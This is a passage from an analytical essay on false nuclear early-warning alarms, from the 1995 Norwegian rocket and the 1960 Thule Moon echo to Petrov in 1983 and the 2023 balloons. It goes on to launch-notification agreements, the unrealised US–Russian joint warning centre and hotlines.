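The timing also counts against the most alarming accounts. Postol estimates that a launch would take four to eight minutes: two to four to send the order, one to three for the missile crews to carry it out, and one for the missiles to get clear of their silos. Forden and colleagues estimate that Moscow would have less than ten minutes from the first radar contact. If this had been a strike on the city, leaders who spent eight or ten minutes watching a radar track would probably have given up the chance to launch before it hit. They may have thought they had longer because the rocket wasn't heading for Moscow, but leaders about to fire would not have waited like this.

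Blair and colleagues are more convincing about what might have happened in a worse year. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, similarly argues that tension was low, Russian officers were sceptical from the start, and the same radar picture could have been much more dangerous during a confrontation. Podvig's 3 out of 10 seems about right for the day itself. There was an alarm, and it lasted most of the time Russia would have had to respond to a real attack, but nobody has produced good evidence that anyone proposed a launch.

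### Who gained from the story

If Yeltsin or his officers exaggerated the alert, they would have needed a reason, and Russian journalists suggested two.

Russia had sent troops into the breakaway republic of Chechnya in December 1994, and by late January the fighting was going badly. Veronika Kutsilo wrote in *Kommersant*, a Moscow newspaper, on 27 January that the war had damaged Russia's image as a military superpower, and that the rocket was useful for a propaganda counter-offensive. By mentioning his half-forgotten nuclear briefcase, Yeltsin reminded the West that Russia still had nuclear weapons.

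This was commentary, and Kutsilo offered no inside information, but she was writing only two days after the launch. Yeltsin's decision to talk publicly about the briefcase also needs some explanation, since a government that believed it had nearly started a nuclear war by mistake might have preferred to keep quiet. The army newspaper's 2014 article says, with surprising frankness, that none of the officers received a reward, but that the episode confirmed Russia's political reputation and restored trust in the armed forces, and that this mattered most at the time.

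The other suggested motive was a quarrel inside the military. According to the 1997 *Izvestia* article, a proposal would have put the warning forces under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operated Russia's land-based missiles. The alarm gave the warning officers a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were and to delay the change.

The quarrel was real, and the Strategic Missile Forces did take over the warning units, holding them from 1997 to 1999. Podvig blames this period for some of the system's decline. But *Izvestia* published its article in August 1997, the year of the transfer, and relied on unnamed "well-informed sources" who may have had a side in the quarrel. It is also unclear how the officers could have planned to exploit an alarm they hadn't known was coming, though they may have exploited it afterwards, which would have taken very little planning.

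Either motive could explain the publicity but not the alarm. The radar picture was misleading, and the duty officers had to report it whatever was happening in Chechnya or the Defence Ministry. The motives matter mainly for assessing Yeltsin's announcement and how much of the later story depends on it.

### The same rocket four years later

On 21 January 1999, the scientists launched a second Black Brant XII from Andøya to continue the work of the first. NASA had described it beforehand as similar to the 1995 rocket. According to Deehr's *A Co-Investigator Project for the Cornell University Cleft Accelerated Plasma Experimental Rocket*, it took off at 06:13:30 universal time, within 15 minutes of the time of day of the 1995 launch, and reached 1,360 kilometres. The launch crew had paused briefly to let fishing boats leave the area where the booster would fall.

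Norway again notified Russia in advance. That day the chief spokesman for the Strategic Missile Forces announced that Russian sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that its path was no threat. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, there was no alarm.

The Jamestown Foundation concluded that communication between the Russian ministries had improved, and that the warning computers could apparently now tell friend from foe. Better communication is the more likely explanation. Russia's warning system had deteriorated since 1995. By March 1998 only three of the nine satellites in elongated orbits were working, and the radar in Latvia that had covered the North Atlantic closed that August. Nothing in the spokesman's statement suggests new software. The Strategic Missile Forces also controlled the warning units by then, so they had an interest in showing that they could handle a Norwegian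 rocket calmly.

Besides the notice, the crews of 1999 had the advantage of experience. After 1995, every Russian warning officer must have heard of Andøya, and they knew what a Black Brant XII looked like on radar because they had tracked one.

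## The Moon, the Sun, a meteor and hobby balloons

Like the Russian crews who tracked the Black Brant, other warning crews have had to learn what harmless things look like on their equipment, often soon after it came into service. The Moon set off an alarm at an American radar station that had been working for less than a week. Sunlight on clouds caused false launch warnings in a Soviet satellite system that was about a year old. In North America, operators detected several small balloons just after changing their radar settings.

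### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

The radar station at Thule, in northwestern Greenland, began limited operations at the start of October 1960 as part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). On 5 October it set off alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history, attributes the alarm to the rising Moon.

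Thule had four fixed antennas, each bigger than a football field, which swept two flat fans of radar beams across the sky at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile coming over the Arctic would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would use these sightings to estimate its path and where it would land. In 1957 the Air Force had asked for a system that could reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but nobody seems to have considered that the Moon could also cause them.

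The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and the radar's range was only about 4,600. But a radar that times an echo normally assumes that it comes from the latest pulse. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, by which time the radar has sent many more pulses. The apparent distance is then

R = c(t − nT) / 2

where c is the speed of light, t is the echo's true travel time, T is the interval between pulses and n is the number of pulses sent since the one that caused the echo. If the radar waited just long enough between pulses to hear from its maximum range, T was about 0.03 seconds and n was more than 80. The Moon would therefore have appeared to be somewhere within 4,600 kilometres, where a missile might be.

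NORAD's staff dismissed the alarm because the computer didn't predict any impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an official 1975 study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command also treated the alarm as false. Neither history records how many minutes this took.

The object was also far too slow to be a missile. Ray writes that it entered the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one, whereas a missile would have taken a minute or two. Even 20 minutes seems too short for the Moon, which climbs less than four degrees an hour at Thule's latitude. Wainstein and colleagues mention echoes in only one fan, so Ray may have the details of the second crossing wrong.

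Time's *Reaching for the Moon* gives a more exciting account, in which "a frantic flap spread over the continent" and bombers stood ready on their runways. Someone telephoned Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had run the project, at home in New Jersey, and he worked out from a description of the signals that they came from the Moon. The two versions are partly compatible, since NORAD could have decided that the alarm was false before anyone knew its cause. But the article is a flattering profile of Holmes, and the official histories mention no such panic.

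In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) adds that the radar reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, a figure that appears in neither official history. He acknowledges that accounts differ on how tense the incident was.

Another popular detail is that someone at NORAD asked where Khrushchev was and was told he was in New York, attending the United Nations. A Soviet attack while he was there seemed inconceivable. The official histories leave this out too, but the story was in print within 13 months. In November 1961 an article in Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, named the officer who asked as Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge that day.

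Engineers changed the system so that echoes from the Moon no longer reached the computer. Wright says they had a reliable solution within a few weeks. More false alarms followed at Thule, some of them caused by vehicles driving near the antennas. Satellites and their fragments also caused false alarms, both at Thule and at a second station in Alaska. The Air Force fitted the vehicles with suppressors and installed a filter for satellites in July 1961. At the time of the Moon alarm, Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which was intended partly to reduce false alarms. Construction of that radar began only that month.

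### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 someone seemed to be jamming the same radar network, which by then had stations in Greenland, Alaska and Yorkshire. Eight days earlier, NORAD had accepted a major upgrade to the network as fully operational. Israel and its neighbours were about to go to war. American commanders regarded full-scale jamming of their warning radars as a potential act of war, because it could hide a missile attack.

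The interference came from the Sun. Three large flares erupted from one group of sunspots in less than two hours, along with some of the strongest radio bursts ever recorded. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues reconstruct the episode in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, using scientific records and the memories of people involved. An observatory in Massachusetts measured 373,000 solar flux units (1 unit = 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz) at 606 megahertz. Nobody was measuring at 440 megahertz, the frequency the radars used, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was extremely strong there too.

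A rough calculation shows how badly this could affect a radar. The noise power that an antenna collects from the Sun, per hertz, is about

P = S A / 2

where S is the strength of the burst and A is the antenna's effective collecting area. (The division by two is there because an antenna usually accepts only one polarization.) With the measured burst and an area of 100 square metres, much less than the size of Thule's reflectors, P is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per hertz. A receiver with a noise temperature of 500 kelvin produces about 7 × 10⁻²¹ by itself, so the Sun would be some 270,000 times louder. Even an antenna that picked up only a thousandth of this, because it was pointing elsewhere, would have trouble detecting a faint echo.

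Knipp and colleagues say some of the antennas pointed directly at the setting Sun, and that Thule was particularly well aligned. This doesn't seem right for Thule at the height of the storm. It was early afternoon there, and the Sun was about 30 degrees above the horizon in the southwest, while the antennas pointed low over the Arctic towards Europe and Asia. The Sun was setting at the station in Yorkshire. At Thule the noise probably came in through the sides and backs of the antennas, which Knipp and colleagues also recognize as a route.

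The Air Force had a small solar forecasting centre inside NORAD's mountain headquarters in Colorado. *Space weather forecasters avert war* (Pratt, 2017) reports that the forecaster on duty, Captain Lee Snyder, had warned at the morning briefing that a large sunspot group might interfere with communications. When the radars failed, the forecasters used reports from solar observatories to persuade commanders in less than an hour that the Sun was the likely cause.

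Meanwhile, at least a few bomber crews had gone to their planes, and some may have reached the runway, but none took off. There are no detailed accounts from the bases, and it isn't known how far up the government the news went. Part of the evidence for the forecasters' role comes from online tributes to their commander, who died in 2015. Several of Knipp's co-authors had also worked in military space forecasting, three of them on the analysis of this event. They knew more about it than anyone else, but they also had reason to be proud of their colleagues' work.

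Knipp and colleagues argue that a bomber launch would have been especially dangerous because the storm had disrupted radio communications and crews were trained to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. But according to Wainstein and colleagues, bombers could take off on an ambiguous warning "under positive control", which meant that crews needed a further order before they could fly on to their targets. A radio failure would therefore have made an attack less likely. A mass takeoff could still have frightened the Soviet Union, whose radars and radios the storm may also have disrupted.

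The title of Pratt's article credits forecasters with averting a war, which goes further than the evidence. The radars had picked up noise but no missiles, and no surviving record shows anyone proposing to attack. But for perhaps an hour, some officers seem to have believed that the Soviet Union had deliberately jammed their main warning system.

After the storm, the Air Force expanded its solar forecasting. Within months a new section was supporting military systems that depended on the upper atmosphere, and by late 1968 the weather service had a plan for a larger organization that would combine its solar observatories and other monitoring. These measures helped officers recognize solar interference with radars, though they didn't prevent it. On 15 July 2002 forecasters warned a military space unit about a solar flare, and a radar site then confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds",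 meaning it had detected several incoming objects that weren't there.

Forecasting the radio bursts is harder. *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation* (2018) examines a later case in which a burst of about 100,000 solar flux units probably disturbed radars. The burst came about 30 minutes after the flare's X-ray peak, and the paper concludes that such bursts still cannot be predicted. Instruments that continuously measure the whole Sun's radio output could at least identify the cause during the interference.

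### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the control centre, a bunker south of the city, and had to decide what to tell his superiors.

The satellites were meant to avoid this kind of mistake. Forden explains that they looked sideways at the American missile fields, so that a rising missile would appear against black space, while American satellites looked down on sunlit clouds. At that sideways angle, sunlight reflected from clouds or snow also had to pass through much more air, which normally weakened it. But that night, when it was afternoon in the United States, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards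 the sensor.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he later said that nobody starts a war "with only five missiles". No radar had confirmed the launches. He had also spent weeks helping to debug the warning system's main computer. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he didn't think a warning from the system could be that certain.

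He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds at "50/50". He then had to wait to see whether missiles appeared on Soviet radars, which would have detected real ones before they landed. Forden thinks the alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes. Investigators identified sunlight as the cause only afterwards, and the public didn't hear about the episode until the 1990s.

Most of this depends on interviews Petrov gave years later, and some details don't fit together well. Chatham House writes that he checked other satellites and that their readings matched the first warning. That is hard to reconcile with a rare alignment of the Sun and one satellite, because a satellite in a different position should have received much less glare. Forden says Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, while Chatham House says he reported it to them as false.

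It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Some accounts suggest that the system may have alerted the Soviet General Staff automatically, in which case he was advising officers who already knew about the warning. Either way, his superiors would have had to accept the warning, and the General Staff would then have had to consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. They too knew that the satellites were unreliable, and by one count 12 had already failed. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but the Soviet Union would not necessarily have fired if he had got it wrong.

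The case is more worrying than the Moon alarm because it happened when American-Soviet relations were at one of their lowest points in the Cold War. Andropov had also set up an intelligence operation to look for signs of an American surprise attack.

Three weeks earlier, a similar mistake had killed 269 people. A Korean airliner flying from Alaska to Seoul strayed over the Kamchatka Peninsula while Soviet radar crews were tracking an American reconnaissance plane nearby. When the two tracks crossed, the crews lost the American plane and followed the airliner instead. A Soviet fighter pilot saw the airliner's flashing lights and reported them, but controllers ordered him to fire. The airliner was a real but harmless aircraft from outside the superpower dispute.

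The Soviet Union later also put warning satellites into geostationary orbit, apparently to get a second view of the missile fields. A cloud that reflects sunlight straight at one satellite usually won't reflect it at another in a different part of the sky. Both satellites would still be infrared, so this falls short of dual phenomenology, but it deals with this error. Forden worries more about what would have happened if the glare had produced hundreds of false launches, because Petrov would then have lost his best argument.

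### A fireball over the Mediterranean, 2002

Nobody mistook the 2002 fireball for a weapon, but someone might have if it had exploded somewhere else.

On 6 June 2002 a meteor exploded over the Mediterranean with about the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. American early warning satellites detected the flash, and officials quickly identified its cause, according to SpaceNews. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were then in a standoff with large armies on their border.

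Brigadier General Simon Worden, a senior officer at US Space Command, connected the two events. In a speech that July, *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* (Worden, 2002), he said that the world had almost seen a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. He later argued that if the object had arrived a few hours earlier, at the same latitude, it could have exploded over one of them and caused a panic that led to nuclear war. Neither country had sensors that could tell a meteor from a nuclear explosion.

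The object could have arrived over Kashmir instead of the central Mediterranean if it had come a little over three hours earlier, because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour and Kashmir is about 50 degrees of longitude farther east.

A large meteor produces a flash and a loud bang, so it could mislead even a government that waits for an explosion before it fires.

But a meteor would not resemble a nuclear attack for long. A nuclear explosion produces a distinctive double flash, radiation and usually radioactive debris, and a meteor produces none of these. A meteor of this size normally breaks up so high that it does little or no damage on the ground. SpaceNews mentions a damaging shock wave, but even when a meteor roughly 30 times as powerful exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, most of the injuries came from broken glass. Local officials could have reported within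 minutes that no city had been destroyed. Russia isn't known to have treated the Chelyabinsk explosion as an attack, though it had better sensors than India or Pakistan had in 2002 and wasn't in a nuclear crisis.

A large meteor is also unlikely to explode over India or Pakistan during a crisis. Meteor explosions the size of the Hiroshima bomb happen somewhere on Earth perhaps once every few years, and the two countries together cover less than 1 percent of the planet's surface, so one should occur over either country every few centuries. The chance of one during any particular month of crisis is roughly one in several thousand.

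Worden had a cause to promote. In the testimony that SpaceRef published, he said the Defense Department had not seen the threat from asteroids as pressing, and that he was speaking as a scientist rather than for the department. The Acronym Institute, which follows disarmament, presented the danger of mistaking a meteor for a nuclear attack as related to the danger of an asteroid impact, and perhaps greater. The worry is reasonable, but the case shows only that a meteor arrived during a crisis, thousands of kilometres away from it.

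No rule or sensor is known to have changed because of the fireball, although the public can now learn about such events more easily. On 30 May 2026 a meteor about three feet wide exploded over New England with a boom that startled people across eastern Massachusetts. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Bright Meteor Lit Up the New England Sky Before Exploding* reports that GOES-19, a civilian weather satellite, detected it. Governments can get information from such a satellite without depending on another country's military.

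### The objects of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The balloon had drifted across Alaska, Canada and much of the United States. The US government said it carried surveillance equipment, while China called it a civilian airship that had blown off course. General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, admitted that his command had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons.

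The radars were partly designed to ignore such things. An air defence radar picks up unwanted echoes from birds, weather and other sources, so its software discards whatever moves too slowly to be an aircraft. Such a filter would also have removed the swans in the Suez story, if there were any. A balloon drifts with the wind, so the filter can discard it too. After the Chinese balloon, VanHerck's staff changed the speed settings and looked more closely at small, slow objects.

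American fighters then shot down three more objects: one off northern Alaska on 10 February, another over Canada's Yukon the next day and a third over Lake Huron on the 12th. The objects were much smaller than the Chinese balloon, and the pilots had trouble describing them. The first missile fired at the Lake Huron object missed.

Officials said one reason for firing was the danger to airliners, since the objects were flying at about 20,000 to 40,000 feet, and that they couldn't rule out surveillance. They didn't think the objects were missiles or bombers, so this was never close to a nuclear alarm. VanHerck told reporters on the 12th that the new radar settings were probably why his command was seeing more objects, which could explain the increase even if no more balloons than usual were in the air that week.

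One of them probably belonged to an amateur radio club in Illinois. The Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade flies small silver balloons that cost at most a few hundred dollars, carry a tiny solar-powered transmitter and can circle the world several times. One balloon last reported its position near the west coast of Alaska, at nearly 39,000 feet. The forecast winds would have carried it over the Yukon on the day the fighter shot down the object there with a missile that cost several hundred thousand dollars. The club was careful not to say that the military had destroyed its balloon.

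On 16 February, six days after the first shootdown, President Biden said that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions, and that nothing connected them to China's surveillance programme. The military soon called off its searches without recovering any wreckage, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly the objects' size and behaviour and, for the Yukon object, the club's tracking data.

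Changing the filter was a reasonable response to missing a real intruder, but the officers who changed it had little experience with the other objects in that airspace. In the months before, software had discarded small balloons, so no one had to identify them. After the change, a commander had to identify each one during a public scare, while politicians were criticizing the government for waiting too long to shoot down the first intruder.

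Biden ordered better tracking of unmanned objects and new rules for deciding when to fire. In February 2024, NORAD detected a small balloon over Utah. Fighter pilots inspected it, found that it couldn't manoeuvre and let it fly on. It was probably a hobby balloon too.

### Balloons and drones since then

Small drones have made the problem more common. On the night of 10 February 2026, the US aviation authority closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for what it said would be ten days, but reopened it the next morning. The Trump administration said Mexican drug cartels had flown drones across the border. Unnamed officials told American reporters that border officers had mistaken a party balloon for a cartel drone and hit it with an anti-drone laser borrowed from the military. Both accounts could be true, since cartels do fly drones in the area.

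Later that month, according to members of Congress, the US military used a laser near the same border to shoot down a drone belonging to the US border agency.

Lithuania had a different problem in October 2025, when balloons from Belarus repeatedly forced Vilnius airport to close. The Lithuanians knew the balloons were carrying smuggled cigarettes, but their government called the flights a hybrid attack, held Belarus responsible for letting them continue, and closed the border. Better radar could not have settled the argument over who was behind the balloons.

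## Launch notices and shared warning data

Rocket launches are planned, unlike meteors or solar flares, so states can tell each other about them beforehand. This advance notice, called a launch notification, is meant to keep other states from mistaking a rocket or missile launch for an attack. Nuclear-armed states have promised each other such notices since 1971, mostly for missile tests. These agreements mostly do not cover research rockets like the one that alarmed Russian crews in 1995.

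The most common kind of notice is a safety warning. Before a launch over the sea, governments tell pilots and ships which area to avoid and when. These warnings don't have to say what the danger is (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026), so a missile test can look the same on paper as gunnery practice.

### Agreements between Washington and Moscow

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other, but the agreement set no minimum notice period. Each also had to tell the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects or suffered interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

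The promise to report unidentified objects arguably required Russia to tell the United States about the rocket during the 1995 alarm, and an American reply could have identified it. None of the main accounts of that morning mentions such a message. The promise to report interference would also have suited the solar storm of 1967, when American officers suspected Soviet jamming, but it was not made until four years later.

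The duty to announce launches was narrow. For the submarine missiles that worried American officers in March 1980, the Soviet Union had to give notice only if their planned path went towards the United States. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have widened the duty somewhat, but President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The agreement *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) dropped the condition about direction and requires at least 24 hours' notice of every such launch. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up. It gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads should land.

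A notice is valid for four days, and the launching side doesn't have to report a cancellation, or a delay that stays within the four days. For a submarine launch, it only has to name the sea, or the quarter of the ocean, that the missile will be launched from. A quarter of the Atlantic is roughly 20 million square kilometres, so the notice does little to narrow down where to look.

The text of this agreement doesn't require the two countries to exchange notices of space launches. Alberque and colleagues write that they do so under it anyway, which may be true. The START I treaty of 1991 extended the notice requirement to long-range missiles used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space, which covers some research flights. The Black Brant was not a converted long-range missile, so neither agreement required the United States to announce its launch.

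### The Hague Code and the Asian agreements

Three later arrangements brought in other countries. None of them clearly covers sounding rockets.

| Arrangement | Launches that need a notice | How far ahead | Space launches covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Missiles leaving national territory towards the other side | No set time | No |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours | No |
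| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space launchers | No set time | Yes |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day window | No |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Space launchers, and missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired broadly towards the other country | 24 hours to 30 days | Yes |

The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary code against the spread of ballistic missiles. Its members send launch notices to one another through the Austrian foreign ministry in Vienna. Each notice should give the rocket's general class, launch window, launch area and planned direction. About 145 states take part, including Russia, the United States, India and Norway, but China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel do not.

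Members have not always sent their launch notices. The United States at first held its notices back while it waited for a separate system with Russia. Russia sent notices from 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that others weren't doing the same. According to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*, the United States agreed in 2010 to announce NASA and commercial space launches and most long-range missile tests, and a diplomat expected Russia to resume its notices. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders can't tell how fully either country complies now.

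India and Pakistan exchange notices through their foreign ministries and the embassies in each other's capitals. Their test missiles must also stay at least 40 kilometres from the border in flight and land at least 75 kilometres from it. These distances help a radar crew more than the date in a notice does, because a missile that comes closer violates the agreement even if the launch was announced.

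The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired one, a BrahMos, more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Including cruise missiles in the agreement wouldn't have helped, because India couldn't have given advance notice of an accidental launch. It could have called Pakistan on its hotlines afterwards, but it didn't, and it acknowledged the launch 48 hours later.

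Russia wanted an agreement with China because most Chinese long-range tests fly north or northeast, towards Russian territory. The two countries must also confirm each launch within 48 hours. But each may now exempt two launches a year, so a Russian crew that detects an unannounced Chinese missile can't conclude that China has broken the rules. The agreement runs until December 2030.

### From the launch range to the radar crew

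Suppose a civilian range plans to launch a large research rocket. Its staff work out when the rocket may fly and where each stage should fall. Aviation and shipping authorities publish the danger areas, and the foreign ministry writes to other governments. In each receiving country, someone must recognize that the letter concerns the warning forces and pass it to the defence ministry. It must then reach the command centre and whoever is on duty at the radar.

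A letter announcing a launch can get lost whenever one office passes it to another, as Norway's probably did in Moscow in the winter of 1994–95. The channel set up in 1987 is shorter, because Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center belongs to its Defence Ministry and a notice from Washington doesn't have to go through the foreign ministry. Notice of an American rocket launched from Norway could in principle have gone through this channel, but no rule required it.

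A notice can also arrive too early to be of much use. Norway sent its letter 35 days before the launch, and the launch period was 27 days long. The crew on duty that morning would have had to remember, or look up, a correct message that had needed no action for weeks. If each notice had covered only four days, as missile notices do, Norway would have needed seven in a row to cover the same period. This would have created more paperwork for the range, but somebody in Moscow would have had seven chances to notice the warning.

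None of the agreements in the table requires a message at the moment of launch. The crew may know that a rocket is due sometime this week, but to tell whether the object on their screen is that rocket, they need its direction, its expected height, and where its stages will fall. Under the Hague Code, countries are expected to give the direction but not the height, even though a research rocket that climbs to 1,400 kilometres looks very different on a distant radar from one that climbs to 100.

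The changes Norway and Russia made after 1995 aren't well documented. The clearest sign of improvement is that the second Black Brant XII caused no known alarm in 1999.

Andøya now launches orbital rockets too. The German company Isar Aerospace made the first attempt in March 2025, but its rocket fell into the sea after about half a minute. The Hague Code covers orbital launches, so Norway should announce them to all members, including Russia, as well as issuing the usual warnings to pilots and ships. It is less clear whether the Code covers large sounding rockets from Andøya, although they may fly higher than the orbital ones.

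### The joint centre in Moscow

A launch notice describes only a planned launch, while shared warning data would show what is actually in the air. That could also help with false alarms that don't involve a rocket. In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange such data, partly because of the 1995 alarm.

The United States and Russia first tried sharing warning data on a small scale. Both governments worried that computers might misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings, so they set up a temporary joint centre in Colorado for the New Year. The United States paid for it, and up to twenty Russian officers were due to take part, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement on Missile Early Warning Center*.

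The permanent centre was to be in Moscow. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) gives its purpose as limiting the consequences of a false warning and preventing a launch because of one. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have staffed it around the clock, with another 62 Russians in support. Forden and colleagues describe an early plan for officers from both countries to sit in the same room with their own displays, where they could look over one another's shoulders.

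The centre would first have covered the two countries' own long-range missiles, and later any ballistic missile they detected with a range above 1,500 kilometres or a peak altitude above 500 kilometres. The Black Brant climbed far above 500 kilometres, so it would have qualified if the officers had counted it as a missile. The Americans could then have reported the launch within minutes and identified it as their own research rocket.

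A companion agreement of December 2000 extended launch notices to all space launches, including those either country made from another country's territory, and to other launches that could disrupt warning systems. Of all the schemes drawn up, this one would have come closest to covering the 1995 rocket.

Neither agreement ever went into operation. About three years after the 1998 announcement, a Pentagon official blamed the delay on Russian demands that the United States pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work, Fox News reported. Both problems were still on the agenda in Moscow in the summer of 2008, according to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008).

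The two governments could probably have settled the tax bill within eight years if they had badly wanted the warning centre. Alberque and colleagues also blame missile defence, which President George W. Bush put ahead of joint risk reduction. Russia refused to start the notice system while the United States was developing defences with NATO in Europe. Forden and colleagues found that many knowledgeable Russians suspected the Americans of wanting to use the centre to study the gaps in Russia's warning system without helping to fill them. Talks continued under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after the United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

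One cheaper way to share data was to send filtered American satellite data to Moscow over a dedicated line, which the US Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost about $5 million in the first five years. But Russian leaders would have had to trust the Americans to send honest data during a surprise attack. Another was to put video cameras at each other's missile silos. Their footage would be harder to fake, but they would not cover submarines.

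During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, a camera at the Montana silos could have shown Soviet officers that no missiles had been launched. If the officers had trusted the picture, it might have resolved the alarm faster than waiting for radar data.

### Explaining an event by hotline

Governments use hotlines to deal with events that nobody planned. The United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963, the year after the U-2 strayed over Chukotka, so Kennedy could not use it to explain the flight while the plane was still in the air. Other pairs of states followed, including India and Pakistan in 1971 and the United States and China in 1998.

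The Moscow–Washington hotline carries written messages between heads of government, which staff must write, translate and deliver. That is fast enough for a stray aircraft that spends more than an hour over the wrong country. But the 1995 alarm lasted only about ten minutes, and a reply could easily have arrived after the rocket had passed its peak. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have a similar link, but their job is to exchange routine notices, not to manage crises.

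A hotline also depends on someone answering. The United States and China set up a military telephone link in 2008, and its rules call for 48 hours' notice except in an emergency. Many attempts to use it have failed, partly because the Chinese Communist Party wants political control over direct contact with the Americans. In August 2022 China cut off all defence contacts with the United States, although two senior officials later got through by telephone. India and China welcomed a hotline between their prime ministers in 2010, but it still doesn't work.

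### What remains after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The 1988 agreement on launch notices remains in force. It has no end date, but either side can leave with 12 months' written notice. A 1989 agreement on announcing major exercises involving strategic forces also remains in force.

Both governments appear to be keeping to the 1988 agreement. Russia said it continued to send notices after suspending New START in 2023, and in August 2026 its Foreign Ministry said the two countries still exchanged them, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but the United States hasn't publicly accused Russia of stopping. American and Russian commanders also restored a direct channel in Europe in February 2026.

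There is much less progress on a new treaty. US officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva that month, but by August the Americans and Russians had no arms control dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This broad aim does not create a new duty to announce anything.

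The most active dispute is about China. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. China had warned several countries and restricted air and sea traffic around the test area. But New Zealand's foreign minister complained that the notice came too late, because China carried out the test within hours of telling his government (Wu and Graham-McLay, 2026, *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific*).

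On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries, including Norway, called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Russia dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it was not addressed to Russia, which already had an arrangement with the Americans. The proposal would set a useful minimum that the Hague Code lacks. But it lists only missiles and space launchers, so it might not cover another Black Brant even if every country accepted it.

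Alberque and colleagues would start with talks between the United States and China, building on the advance notice that China gave several countries of a 2024 Pacific missile test. They also suggest an exchange among the United States, Britain and France that Russia and China might later join. Several of their proposals would have Britain take the lead, and the British government paid for the study. But past experience supports their preference for modest agreements, since the short 1988 text has lasted while the joint centre never opened.

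### Could a notice hide an attack?

A state planning a surprise attack could announce a test and send a real weapon instead. In a crisis, officers might also dismiss an honest notice as a trick.

A launch notice doesn't always mean a test. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice was true, and it was useful because Washington learned from it that the missile wasn't headed for the United States.

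The best answer to both worries is for crews to check the flight against its notice, comparing the launch point, direction, number of rockets and predicted impact area. In 1995 the rocket's remaining path was fixed a minute and a half after launch, so a crew with the coordinates of the last stage's landing area could soon have seen that the predicted impact area matched. A mismatch would have given the crew more reason for alarm than if they had received no notice.

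A launch notice is also a poor disguise for an attack because the other side learns from it when and where to point its sensors. China seems to dislike the idea of a notice agreement with the United States partly for this reason. A notice for one rocket also doesn't cover fifty, so it might hide a first shot but hardly the massive attack that would have to follow.

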